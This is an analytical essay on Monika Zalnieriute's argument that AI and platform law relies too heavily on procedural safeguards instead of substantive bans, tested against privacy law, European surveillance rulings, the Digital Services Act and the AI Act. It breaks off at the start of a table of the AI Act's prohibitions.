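# Monika Zalnieriute's critique of "procedural fetishism" and her call for a new digital constitution

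## Zalnieriute, digital constitutionalism and the difference between procedure and substance

Monika Zalnieriute is a legal scholar who studies how governments and companies use AI and how the law tries to restrain them. Since 2021 she has argued that the law relies too heavily on procedures, such as audits, transparency reports and appeals, and sets too few limits on what companies and states may do. She calls this "procedural fetishism" and thinks it is harmful because companies that follow the procedures look legitimate even when their practices have not changed. She wants binding prohibitions and a redistribution of the wealth and power of the largest technology companies.

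Zalnieriute is a research professor at the law faculty of Vilnius University in Lithuania. According to the university's profile, *Žalnieriūtė Monika, Research Prof. Dr*, she took her doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence in 2014. That year she also co-wrote a Council of Europe report on ICANN, the private body that runs the internet's domain name system, and on how well its policies fit with human rights. She wrote most of the work relevant to this report while at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. She is now studying AI in courts under a European fellowship that runs from 2025 to 2027, and in 2026 she and Agnė Limantė published a Cambridge handbook on the subject.

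### One city and two possible laws

Suppose a city wants to add facial recognition to the cameras in its railway stations. One law might require the city to write an impact assessment first, put up notices at the entrances, and let people appeal if the system wrongly flags them. These are procedural safeguards, rules about how someone makes, checks or explains a decision. Another law might forbid the city to match faces in public places. That is a substantive limit, a rule about what anyone may do, whatever steps they take first.

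The choice of law determines which complaints a passenger can bring. Under the assessment law, she can object that the city overlooked a risk, that the notice was too small, or that the system mistook her for someone else. Even if she wins on all three points, the cameras will stay, because the city only has to produce a fuller assessment, put up a bigger sign or correct the record. If she objects to anyone scanning her face on the way to work, however accurately, she has no ground of appeal under that law, whereas the ban prohibits the scanning itself.

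Real laws mix procedure and substance. If an independent body could refuse permission after reading the assessment, and the law specified when it must refuse, the assessment procedure would include a substantive limit. A ban, in turn, does little without procedures for inspectors to examine the cameras' software and for courts to hear complaints.

In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute (2023) grants that procedures play "a valuable role" in making automated decisions accurate, consistent and fair, but she objects to relying on them alone. Her examples of substantive limits include bans on collecting or using data in particular circumstances, and she sees "first seeds of substantive-focused regulation" in American cities' moratoriums on facial recognition.

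Proceduralism, the respectable theory behind the assessment law, is the view that a decision or an institution gets its legitimacy from the procedure behind it. It appeals because people who will never agree on the right outcome may still agree on a fair way to reach one. Residents who disagree about the cameras could at least accept an honest assessment and a fair hearing. Zalnieriute objects to this neutrality because lawmakers and judges who stick to procedure never have to say whether the practice itself is acceptable.

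### Digital constitutionalism

Zalnieriute's main target is digital constitutionalism, a field of scholarship and advocacy that applies constitutional ideas, such as rights and limits on power, to digital technology and the companies that run it. The field grew out of a gap in the law. Constitutional rights generally bind the state but not private companies. People can go to court over free speech if the government silences them, but if a social network does, they can usually rely only on a contract that the network's lawyers wrote.

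Lawyers have been trying to close this gap since about 1999, and *Digital constitutionalism* (Celeste, 2019) classifies their proposals. Fitzgerald wanted ordinary state law on contracts, competition, privacy and intellectual property to set the limits. Berman thought American courts should apply the Constitution itself to private companies. Nicolas Suzor, who wrote a doctoral thesis on virtual communities in 2010, gave the project its present name and wanted constitutional principles to shape contract law. Five years later, Gill, Redeker and Gasser used the same name for the many declarations meant to set out a bill of rights for the internet.

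Suzor's later work best shows the field's aims. Suzor (2016), a draft of *Digital constitutionalism*, opens with Facebook's experiment in voting. In 2009, after a backlash over its terms of service, Facebook promised its users a say in them. Votes would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. By the end of 2012 it had dropped binding votes and changed its privacy policy, although 88% of the 668,872 voters were opposed. Those voters were less than 1% of Facebook's more than one billion users.

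Under contract law, such users can do almost nothing except leave. Suzor therefore proposes judging platforms by rule-of-law values. He asks whether users have really consented to a platform's rules, whether the rules are transparent, fairly stable and the same for everyone, whether the platform enforces them fairly, and whether it respects "substantive human rights". He applied these tests to the terms of service of 15 major platforms, which did poorly. The final version of his article, *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018), appeared in the journal *Social Media + Society*.

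In the abstract of *Against Procedural Fetishism* (*Indiana Journal of Global Legal Studies*, 2023), Zalnieriute writes that digital constitutionalism "to date, has been proceduralist". Suzor is partly a counterexample, since his list includes human rights and a right can forbid things outright. But most of the list concerns how a platform governs, and he leaves human rights out when he names the values with a good claim to be universal: transparency, predictability, procedural fairness and consent. Her claim holds as a description of the field's emphasis, but it is too strong as a description of everything the field contains.

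Digital constitutionalism is not inherently procedural. Celeste, who set out to reconcile the rival usages of the term, defines it as "the ideology that adapts the values of contemporary constitutionalism to the digital society". He uses "ideology" neutrally, to mean a structured set of values, and says that this one aims to protect fundamental rights and balance powers. A substantive rule, such as a ban on some use of data, could serve those aims as well as a procedural one, such as an audit. Zalnieriute therefore objects to what scholars and lawmakers have done in the name of digital constitutionalism, which may be why she still frames her own proposal as a new digital constitution.

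### Technological due process

Zalnieriute traces much of the emphasis on procedure to an analogy between technology companies and states. Because these companies now have a power over speech, commerce and elections that resembles the power of states, lawyers turned to the safeguards that restrain states. She singles out the early work of Danielle Keats Citron and Frank Pasquale as influential, beginning with an article by Citron that she dates to 2007 (the printed pages are dated 2008).

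In *Technological Due Process*, Citron wrote about government agencies. Due process, in American law, means roughly that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important away from them. For general rules, the protection is instead a public consultation before the agency adopts them. Citron saw that computer systems bypassed both protections. They cut off people's medical benefits and food stamps, kept people off aeroplanes, and named parents as owing child support, often without meaningful notice. Hearings did not help much, because the hearing officers tended to assume that the computer was right.

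The programmers changed the rules as they turned them into code, usually without meaning to. In Colorado, the benefits system asked applicants for food stamps whether they were beggars. It also applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, although federal and state law did not allow them.

Citron's remedies are specific:

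- Hearing officers should explain how far they relied on the computer's answer.
- Vendors should publish the source code, with exceptions for systems such as the no-fly list.
- Agencies should run test cases, written by independent policy experts, before launch, during the rollout and after every change of policy.
- Review boards should let the public comment on a system's design and testing.
- Agencies should consider not automating any policy that never went through formal or informal rulemaking.

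The last item looks like a substantive limit, but an agency can lift it by completing the missing procedure. The other items are procedural in the ordinary sense.

It is also a good list, as the Colorado patients show. The law already entitled them to their benefits, but the code departed from the law, and proper testing or published code could have exposed the error. Such procedures protect an existing substantive rule. They do much less where the rule is missing or is itself the problem, which are the cases Zalnieriute has in mind. Testing can show that a facial recognition system follows the city's policy perfectly, but this does not help a resident who objects to the policy.

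A few years later, Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, asked for similar protections against automated scoring by private companies, such as credit scoring. They wanted regulators to be able to test the systems and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge a decision based on a wrong score. Citron's position later shifted. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) complained that the debate lacked broader, structural criticism of agencies that automate, though they still wanted agencies to use technology where it strengthens their legitimacy. They remain some distance from Zalnieriute's position, but they concede that due process does not cover everything.

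### From the rule of law to procedural fetishism

Zalnieriute's earlier work used a standard much like Suzor's. In *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making*, Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2019) examined systems in several countries that either follow rules written by a programmer or derive rules from historical data. The decisions ranged from social security payments to time in detention. They concluded that automation can both enhance and detract from rule-of-law values. The work was part of a research stream on technology and the rule of law, according to the UNSW Allens Hub's page *Monika Zalnieriute*.

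The rule of law is mainly a procedural standard. On most accounts, it requires a government to act openly, consistently and equally, under the supervision of the courts. A government could meet most of those demands while running a surveillance programme that many citizens would want to forbid. Some accounts also include substantive rights, so invoking the rule of law does not settle whether a standard is purely procedural. Still, in 2023 Zalnieriute wrote that scholars had embraced a "liberal framework, focused on individual rights, transparency, due process" without asking whether it could tackle power. Her own 2019 article fits that description fairly closely.

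The change was gradual, or at least the publications overlap. *Automating government decision-making* (Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams, 2021) again used the rule of law as its standard, because governments and scholars worldwide accept it as guidance on how a state should operate. In the same year, Zalnieriute published two solo essays in which she was much more suspicious from the start.

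The earlier paper, *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (Zalnieriute, 2021), examines the transparency initiatives of IBM, Google and Facebook and argues that publicity about openness draws attention away from the companies' power and policies. Zalnieriute modelled the term on "ethics-washing", the charge that companies adopt ethical principles for show, and meant hers as the wider criticism. The paper's subtitle already includes the phrase "procedural fetishism". It appeared in a special issue on transparency edited by Ida Koivisto of the University of Helsinki. The announcement of the issue's conference, C4eJournal's *Transparency in the Digital Environment* (2021), also raised the question of whether seeing into "the chambers of power" lets anyone fix what is wrong there.

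In June she applied the phrase to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021), an essay for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, she accused the court of checking the safeguards around bulk surveillance and passing over its "substantive legality". A court has no brand or product to promote, so the idea now had to cover more than public relations.

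Zalnieriute's 2023 Indiana article widened her critique again, to include scholars. It appeared in a symposium issue, edited by Angelo Golia and Gunther Teubner, on what a constitution for the digital world might look like. The issue drew on societal constitutionalism, which holds that constitutional norms can grow from parts of society such as the economy or the internet, as well as from states. In *Societal Constitutionalism in the Digital World*, Teubner and Golia (2023) wanted the field to look beyond the state, political power and individual rights. Zalnieriute shares the wish to bind companies as well as governments, but her article fits the issue a little awkwardly because in its abstract she calls for hard law, taxes and stronger enforcement, which come mostly from states.

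Later that year she adapted the article into the closing chapter of *Money, Power, and AI*, a Cambridge collection that she edited with Zofia Bednarz. She replaced the "tech companies" of the Indiana abstract with "AI companies" and now called her programme a "new social contract for the age of AI". The chapter also discusses the Automated State, her term for government that runs on automated decisions, at greater length.

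By this point "procedural fetishism" had acquired two meanings, and both appear in the chapter. In one place it means "an overemphasis and focus on procedural safeguards", together with the assumption that they can tame power, which is a mistake well-meaning people can make. Elsewhere it means a deliberate strategy that companies and states use to turn the public away from questions about power. Zalnieriute can show overreliance by showing that the safeguards leave a harmful practice in place. To show a strategy, she also has to show that somebody wanted that result, and a judge or law professor putting too much faith in audits does not prove that.

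## How procedural safeguards can protect the power they are meant to limit

Zalnieriute argues that procedure looks politically neutral, which lets officials avoid hard questions. She also argues that it makes outcomes seem fair, that it draws attention away from larger problems, and that companies deliberately use it for these purposes. Only the last claim requires evidence of motives.

### Neutrality, fairness and distraction

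An official who orders an impact assessment for the station cameras avoids a fight with both the police and the people who want the cameras gone. Zalnieriute thinks this is much of procedure's appeal, because officials can appear to regulate "without actually prohibiting any practices or conduct". Her explanation is convincing when an official was asked whether to prohibit a practice, had the power to decide, and answered a procedural question instead. It is less convincing for a regulator whose statute only lets it check paperwork, because that regulator is not avoiding a decision it could have made. The complaint then belongs with the legislature.

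Zalnieriute bases the claim about fairness on psychological research from the 1980s, which Tom Tyler summarises in *Why People Obey the Law*. The research found that people's judgement of a decision depends a great deal on how an authority reaches it, and not only on what they get out of it, as psychologists had assumed. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, cites the same book and notes that the effect is stronger in settings such as trials, where procedure matters more. This could explain why a company would want something that looks like a court, but it does not establish that a hollow procedure reassures people as well as a real one. People may also be right to care about a fair hearing.

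Surveys of American internet users are more relevant because they show a procedural safeguard giving people false confidence. Waldman cites work by Joseph Turow and colleagues, who found that more than half of respondents believed a company with a privacy policy does not share their information with anyone. A privacy policy only describes what the company does with data, which may include selling it.

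The distraction claim is harder to prove. Zalnieriute complains that scholars busy designing audit tools neglect the dominance of American companies, the badly paid online workers behind AI systems, and the mining that supplies the hardware. To blame procedure for this neglect, she would have to show that people would otherwise have paid attention to these problems. Her own chapter contains counterexamples on market concentration, including five bipartisan bills in the US Congress aimed at the power of technology companies and the record $2.8 billion fine that China's competition regulator imposed on Alibaba.

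Her argument is stronger on labour and mining, which the EU's AI Act, still a proposal when she wrote, did not address. But a law consisting only of bans on particular uses of AI could omit them just as easily. Elsewhere in the chapter she criticises the EU for regulating AI as a consumer product, and that approach seems to explain the omission better than procedure does.

Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* makes a more modest version of the distraction claim. He argues that lawyers have grown so used to individual rights and internal compliance that these now look like the "normal, ordinary, commonsense" form of privacy law. On this account, procedure narrows what lawyers think to propose, even if nobody planned it.

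### Google, IBM and Facebook

Zalnieriute thinks this protection of power is planned. Her 2021 term "transparency-washing" described companies that publicise their openness. By 2023 she was using "procedural washing", which also covers companies that comply with a binding law only in form, and governments that help them. She gives three motives for companies to regulate themselves, each with an example: improving their public image, making a profit, and keeping lawmakers away.

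In 2019 Google set up an outside advisory council to help put its AI principles into practice. Its members included Kay Coles James, whom Zalnieriute describes as an anti-LGBTI advocate and a sponsor of climate change denial. Google would not reveal how it had chosen her, and protests by its employees forced it to scrap the council. This is a reasonable example of a company that wanted to pick its own overseers, but the council did not pacify anyone, and it drew attention to Google's choices. Zalnieriute also faults Google for keeping its selection criteria secret, which is itself a procedural complaint.

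The IBM example has even less to do with procedure. In 2012 IBM supplied video surveillance technology to police in the Philippines, and Zalnieriute writes that the technology served Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs, which involved extrajudicial killings. Duterte became president only in 2016, so the sale came well before the national campaign. IBM defended the technology's purpose, saying the deal "was intended for legitimate public safety activities", and did not point to an audit or a review board. The case is a good argument for a substantive limit on such sales, but it is not evidence that procedure hid anything.

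Facebook's Oversight Board fits the theory much better. The Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove individual posts or leave them up. Zalnieriute objects that it reviews these decisions and not the company's overarching policies. This is slightly overstated, because the Board can also recommend policy changes, though the company is free to reject them. A user can therefore win back a deleted post through a process much like a court case, while Facebook continues to collect data and sell advertising as before.

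She argues that Facebook created the Board to make itself look just and to stave off regulation. She points out that the company invited competitors to use the Board as well, as though it were setting up a regulator for the whole industry. The invitation suggests such a motive, but internal documents or a record of lobbyists citing the Board as a reason not to legislate would be better evidence. Facebook may also have wanted outsiders to take over decisions that were making it unpopular.

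The history of the privacy policy is stronger evidence of strategy than any of her three examples. According to Waldman, American companies first adopted privacy policies to stave off regulation, and many more websites posted them after the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, threatened stricter rules. He also counted 53 times that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, spoke of giving users more choice and control when he testified to the US Senate in 2018. Offering users more settings is convenient for the company because senators might otherwise ask whether it should collect the data at all.

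### From a vague duty to a checklist

Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff to find out how a company can comply with a privacy law and still defeat its purpose. He takes the pattern from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied American employment law. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate but does not define discrimination. Personnel departments responded with policies, training, diversity officers and complaints procedures. The Supreme Court encouraged them when it suggested in 1986 that a good complaints procedure might help an employer accused of sexual harassment, and in 1998 it made such procedures part of a formal defence.

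Edelman found that judges first mentioned these structures, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually sometimes took their mere existence as proof that the employer had obeyed the law. A company could benefit in court from a policy it never enforced.

Waldman sees the same thing happening to privacy law. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to build in privacy "by design and by default", but it does not tell an engineer what to build. From there the process runs roughly as follows:

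1. The company's lawyers and privacy staff decide what the duty means. The law is concerned with risks to users, but they often read it as a matter of risk to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad press.
2. They turn their reading into a checklist or template, or buy one. A trade association's directory of privacy technology vendors grew from 51 companies in 2017 to 192 in 2018.
3. Engineers run a new product past the list. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".
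4. The company keeps the paperwork for its own defence. Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals Waldman asked agreed with an executive who had told him, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".
5. A regulator or court accepts the paperwork as proof that the company obeyed the law.

Waldman's evidence is weakest for the last step. The GDPR had applied for less than two years when his article came out, and he says that the process is incomplete. He grants that many compliance structures restrain abusive uses of data, and that many privacy professionals work hard for users. His interviews are good evidence that box-ticking happens, but he spoke to too few people to show how common it is.

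Under the traditional US regime of notice and consent, a company avoids liability as long as it posts a privacy policy describing what it does with people's data. Waldman thinks the only really clear rule in the FTC's privacy cases is "do not lie". He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year. A company can collect more or less what it likes if it posts an accurate description that hardly anyone reads. This is probably the strongest example for Zalnieriute's argument, because the procedure comes with no substantive duty.

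Companies that settle a privacy case with the FTC often have to submit an independent assessment about every two years. Unlike auditors, who examine the evidence, the assessors can rely on what the company's managers assert. In a 2012 assessment of Google, the assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and cited the company's own answers as evidence. Waldman writes that Facebook could "lie routinely" to the FTC in its assessments under a 2011 order. The settlement that followed in 2019 still allowed the assessor to work entirely from documents that Facebook provided.

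Zalnieriute draws on Waldman to argue for substantive limits, but his evidence supports better procedures at least as well. An inspector who could examine Facebook's systems would have been harder to fool. Edelman's case is an even bigger problem for Zalnieriute's argument, since the ban on discrimination is itself a substantive limit, and employers still weakened it with paperwork. The same could happen to Zalnieriute's proposed ban on "manipulative technologies", because company lawyers would be the first to decide what counts as manipulative. A precise prohibition, such as one on matching faces in public places, would be harder to weaken.

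### The 26 studies

Zalnieriute writes that 26 recent studies examined the GDPR and US data privacy laws, and that "none have found any meaningful influence" on the protection of people's data. She cites a literature review, Lancieri's (2022) *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap*, which reported that none of 26 studies had found "a meaningful improvement" in people's data privacy. She reports his conclusion fairly, but the "US data privacy laws" she mentions were one law, the California Consumer Privacy Act.

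The conclusion is less certain than it sounds. In a draft from May 2021, Lancieri listed 22 studies, nearly all of them about Europe. Many of the researchers scanned websites for cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a visitor, or checked the notices that ask for consent to them. One team looked at 2,000 popular websites and found that 92% tracked visitors before giving them any notice. But another team measured connections between internet providers' networks, which is a poor test of privacy.

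Several of the researchers did find improvements. Lancieri considered four results more favourable to the GDPR than the rest, including the first three below but not the fourth.

| What the researchers measured | Change after the GDPR | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies' tracking cookies on 5,100 popular EU websites | 9% fewer on the median site | No change in tracking by the largest companies, such as Google and Facebook |
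| Other companies' tracking cookies on 110,000 websites | 12% fewer | Websites' connections to outside companies, another sign of tracking, returned to their old level |
| Permissions in the 50 most downloaded Android apps | Fewer requests, especially for contacts, location and microphone | More frequent use of the camera, microphone and body sensors |
| Cookies on travel websites | 12.5% fewer | The remaining users were easier to follow, and tracking rose by 8% overall |

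Whether "none" is right depends on whether a fall of 9% or 12% is meaningful. Lancieri thought it was not, because cookie scans miss other ways of tracking people, and Google and Facebook had moved some of their tracking into code that the scans do not detect. He suspected that violations were more widespread than anyone had measured. But he also warned that it was too early for a final verdict, and these figures come from the GDPR's first few years.

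His wording also changed in a summary for CEPA, a think tank, where he wrote that none of the studies, by then 25, had found "meaningful legal compliance". Compliance is different from privacy, because a website can break the rules on consent notices while collecting less data than before, or follow them perfectly and collect just as much.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a later literature review on data rights, some researchers found that these rights work in particular situations, but doubts about rights-based systems as a whole were growing. Regulators and legal professionals agreed that the GDPR had given individuals more power, though both groups have a stake in the law. The GDPR seems to have modestly reduced some visible kinds of tracking but had little effect on the largest platforms, which is a disappointing result for such an ambitious law.

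This does not show that procedure is to blame. A website that tracks people before showing them a notice is openly breaking the law rather than pretending to comply. Lancieri blames the market power of large companies, the difficulty of seeing what they do with data, and weak enforcement. In the GDPR's first 18 months, European regulators received more than 275,000 complaints and issued 785 fines. A ban enforced as weakly would probably have disappointed too.

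Some of the findings do fit the idea of procedural washing. Researchers who examined 1,000 European consent notices found that 57% nudged people towards options that were worse for their privacy. Those websites asked for permission, but in a way that made refusal less likely.

### Bagley's complaint about procedure

Bagley (2019), an American law professor, had already used nearly the same phrase as Zalnieriute for a different complaint. *The Procedure Fetish* argues that strict procedural rules hamper government agencies. Administrative lawyers usually defend these rules by saying they make powerful agencies legitimate and stop industries from capturing them. Bagley calls this defence "overdrawn and harmful", and thinks procedure can make agencies less legitimate and easier to capture.

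A review in the online law journal Jotwell explains that well-funded companies that deal with an agency repeatedly can use its procedural obligations to obstruct it. Even when they lose, the agency has spent money on protecting its rules from lawsuits that it could have spent on enforcement. In a post for the blog Notice & Comment, Bagley wrote that his main target was "my friends on the left". He accused Republican politicians of promoting more procedure because they knew it would hamstring agencies. If he is right about their motives, this is a clearer case of procedure as a deliberate strategy than Google's council or IBM's cameras.

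Bagley and Zalnieriute agree that procedure is not neutral, that it often helps large companies, and that lawyers are too quick to treat it as a source of legitimacy. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Bagley proposed judging the administrative state by "how well it works" rather than by how tightly the law constrains it. Zalnieriute would presumably agree that it should be judged by how well it works, but not that legal constraint should be dropped as a measure.

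Zalnieriute could not so easily accept Bagley's case for freeing agencies to act, because she fears the state as well as companies. Many of the bans she favours, such as those on facial recognition, would restrict the police and other public bodies. Her chapter opens with Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly told welfare recipients they owed the government money. An agency with fewer procedures to follow could ban a harmful use of AI sooner, but it could also launch another scheme like Robodebt sooner.

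Still, she needs the kind of agency he describes. Someone has to write and enforce her prohibitions, and the companies affected will use every available procedure to delay them. The two positions are compatible if the law treats an agency writing rules for Google differently from one cutting off a person's benefits. The first would benefit from fewer procedural requirements, but the second should still have to give notice and a hearing.

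Zalnieriute concedes that procedures play "a valuable role", which leaves room for this distinction, but she does not develop it or offer a test for telling a useful safeguard from washing. According to the Jotwell review, Bagley advises weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each procedure. On that approach, Citron's test cases for benefits software would do rather well, while the FTC's assessments would do badly, at least while assessors can take a company's word for what it does.

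## The argument tested on surveillance, social media and AI law

### Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom

Zalnieriute's main example from the courts is a case that the United Kingdom lost at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Journalists and human rights groups brought the case after Edward Snowden revealed American and British surveillance programmes in 2013. The Court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges gave the final ruling on 25 May 2021.

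The case mostly concerned bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency collects communications on a huge scale and filters them with search terms. Analysts then examine some of the results. Unlike a police phone tap, which usually targets a suspect, bulk interception mostly collects the communications of people the agency does not suspect of anything.

The judges found unanimously that the British system violated the right to private life. The Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), lists three deficiencies:

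- A government minister authorised the interception, and no body independent of the executive had to agree.
- Applications for warrants left out the categories of search terms.
- Officials did not need internal approval before using a search term tied to one person, such as an email address.

A state can correct all three without intercepting fewer messages, which is why Zalnieriute reads the ruling as permission. In her Verfassungsblog essay she calls it a "green light for governments", because the Court held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the European Convention on Human Rights. By then Britain had replaced the law in question with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which kept bulk interception and added approval by a judicial commissioner. The ruling did not cover the new Act, though Woods, in *Examining the ECtHR ruling in the Big Brother Watch case*, thinks it inherited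 some of the old law's shortcomings.

The Court also expanded its list of safeguards. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) it had named six things that a country's surveillance law must specify. The new list has eight:

| Six safeguards of 2006 | Eight criteria of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Offences that can lead to interception | Grounds for authorising bulk interception |
| Categories of people affected | Circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications |
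| – | Procedure for authorisation |
| Procedure for examining, using and storing data | Procedures for selecting, examining and using material |
| Precautions when sharing data | Precautions when sharing material |
| Limit on duration; rules on erasure (two safeguards) | Limits on duration and storage, with rules on erasure (one criterion) |
| – | Supervision by an independent authority |
| – | Independent review afterwards |

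All three additions concern who approves or checks the interception. The criteria on grounds and duration could restrict interception more directly, but the Court only requires the law to define those grounds and limits clearly. Zalnieriute adds that the Court never explained whether a state must meet all eight criteria, and she expects "vague conformity" to be enough.

That prediction may be too gloomy. The barrister Julian Milford (2021) pointed out on the day of the ruling that the Court gives states wide discretion over the type of interception but less over the safeguards. Britain lost even though it had a good deal of oversight. But Milford's distinction also supports Zalnieriute's main point, since states have the most freedom on the question she cares about most, whether to intercept in bulk at all.

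She calls this avoidance, but the Court did answer her question, and she dislikes the answer.

The Court treated bulk interception as "a valuable technological capacity to identify new threats in the digital domain". In a Swedish case decided the same day, it held that no alternative would be sufficient. Zalnieriute can fairly object that the judges took the benefits largely on trust. But they still made a substantive judgment, though a deferential one, and did not use better safeguards as a substitute for it.

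Only one judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, rejected bulk interception in principle. He called the new safeguards "inadmissibly vague" and accused the majority of opening "the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak accepted the practice but complained that the ruling lacked "any clear substantive protection against disproportionate interference". Their complaint resembles Zalnieriute's, but one of their main remedies, authorisation by a judge, is itself procedural.

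The Court approved the rules for receiving intelligence from foreign services by 12 votes to 5. The same three judges and Judge Ranzoni also dissented on this point in their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2021), but otherwise agreed with the judgment. Zalnieriute's outright opposition to mass surveillance therefore had very little support among the judges.

### Facial recognition and encryption in Strasbourg

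Two later cases against Russia come closer to setting substantive limits. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. Police used facial recognition to identify Glukhin and, days later, to find and arrest him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration.

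In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It criticised the lack of safeguards in Russian law, but it also held that such a minor offence could not justify such an intrusive technology. On that reasoning, better procedural safeguards alone would not have made the police's use of the technology lawful.

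In her case note *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Zalnieriute criticises the Court for never asking whether police should use facial recognition in the underground at all, and argues that it so "inadvertently sanctioned its use". She infers from the Court's emphasis on Glukhin's harmless behaviour that a more serious offence could justify the technology. That inference is reasonable, but the Court expressly confined itself to his case, which leaves the general question open. Palmiotto and Menéndez González, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, read the ruling as finding the technology incompatible with the values of a democratic society. It seems safest to read the ruling as a limit on using facial recognition against peaceful protesters.

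*Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) sets a clearer limit. Russian law required messaging services to store all messages for six months and data about them for a year, and to help the security services decrypt the messages. In 2017 the security services demanded the means to read the messages of six Telegram users. Telegram refused because these users had switched on end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys on their own devices. It argued that it could comply only by weakening encryption for everyone.

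The Court accepted this argument and ruled that the duty to decrypt was "not proportionate to the legitimate aims pursued". Requiring a warrant would not solve the problem, because weakened encryption would still expose people not named in any warrant.

The judges were more cautious about storage. They called the interference "exceptionally wide-ranging and serious", then turned to the safeguards on access. In *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Erik Tuchtfeld finds this "methodologically unconvincing" and applies Zalnieriute's term "procedural fetishism" to the Court's reluctance. The same judgment therefore contains both a substantive limit and an example of the proceduralism she criticises.

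Zalnieriute suspects that the Court is stricter with authoritarian states than with Western democracies. Neither Russian case can disprove this. But Tuchtfeld notes that in *Škoberne*, decided two days after *Podchasov*, another chamber classified mass retention of communications data as unlawful in itself. That case was against Slovenia, an EU democracy, so it is some evidence against her suspicion.

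### Griffin on the Digital Services Act

Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar at Sciences Po in Paris, tests the idea on social media in "Procedural Fetishism in the Digital Services Act", an article in Di Stefano, Mignot-Mahdavi and colleagues' *Special Issue on Law and Technology* (2025). The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Griffin concentrates on Articles 14 to 21, whose main duties are these:

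- **Article 14:** publish clear content rules and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately.
- **Article 15:** publish reports on content moderation.
- **Article 16:** give people an easy way to report illegal content.
- **Article 17:** give users reasons for removing or restricting their content.
- **Article 20:** let users appeal within the platform, with some human supervision.
- **Article 21:** let users go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

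Platforms remain largely free to choose the rules they must explain and apply. Griffin's first criticism is that few people may use these rights in practice. Her main evidence is American copyright law, which has let users contest removals for decades. Studies consistently find that users rarely do so, even where mistakes seem common. In a simulation of Facebook appeals, people tended to attack the system as biased or defend their own character, neither of which shows that a post complied with the rules.

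Her second criticism would apply even if everyone appealed. Suppose a moderation system is a few percentage points more likely to remove posts by people of colour. This is unfair, but a reviewer may not be able to identify any particular decision as wrong. Similarly, Facebook's real-name policy endangers abuse victims and others who need anonymity, even when it is applied consistently.

Griffin also thinks the procedures could do harm. Platforms and regulators may spend money on individual appeals that they could have spent on less biased systems or better working conditions for moderators. The procedures may also make platforms look more legitimate, though she reports mixed evidence for this. One study of Twitter users linked perceived fairness to legitimacy, while another found that appeals made a platform seem less legitimate, probably because users found them frustrating.

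Figures published since then are less discouraging than the copyright evidence. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed roughly 30% of them. Tens of millions of corrections are a real benefit. Still, platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so users appeal only a small share of them, and the totals do not show whether disadvantaged users appeal less often.

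The independent bodies are much smaller. The Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 they reviewed about 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who go that far probably have unusually strong cases, so this is not an error rate for moderation in general, but it does suggest that internal appeals miss many mistakes.

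Griffin sees some value in the Act. Researchers can request internal data from platforms with more than 45 million EU users, which could expose biases that no single user would notice. Those platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to free expression and equality. Article 14 requires all platforms to take fundamental rights into account when they enforce their rules.

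She finds support in *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), where the EU's Court of Justice held that appeals alone do not adequately protect users from automatic copyright filters, and that the filters themselves must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material. Griffin thinks similar reasoning could require platforms to reduce errors and bias in advance. But she worries that companies will interpret the vague risk duties to suit themselves, and that the Commission will press them to remove more content when it should also worry about wrongful removals.

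Enforcement so far partly supports both her criticism and her hopes. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users properly explain their appeals or supply evidence. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X that December, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. These are mainly transparency failures. But in February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scrolling and autoplay. That case concerns the product itself and relies on the risk duties that Griffin hoped regulators would use.

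### The AI Act's prohibitions

Zalnieriute thought the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act neglected mining, labour and energy use, but she saw its prohibitions as possible "first seeds" of substantive regulation. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption. This is a procedural response to her complaint about energy use, and the Act still does little about mining or the pay of data workers.

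The original eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Most have conditions or exceptions:

| Prohibited practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only if they distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
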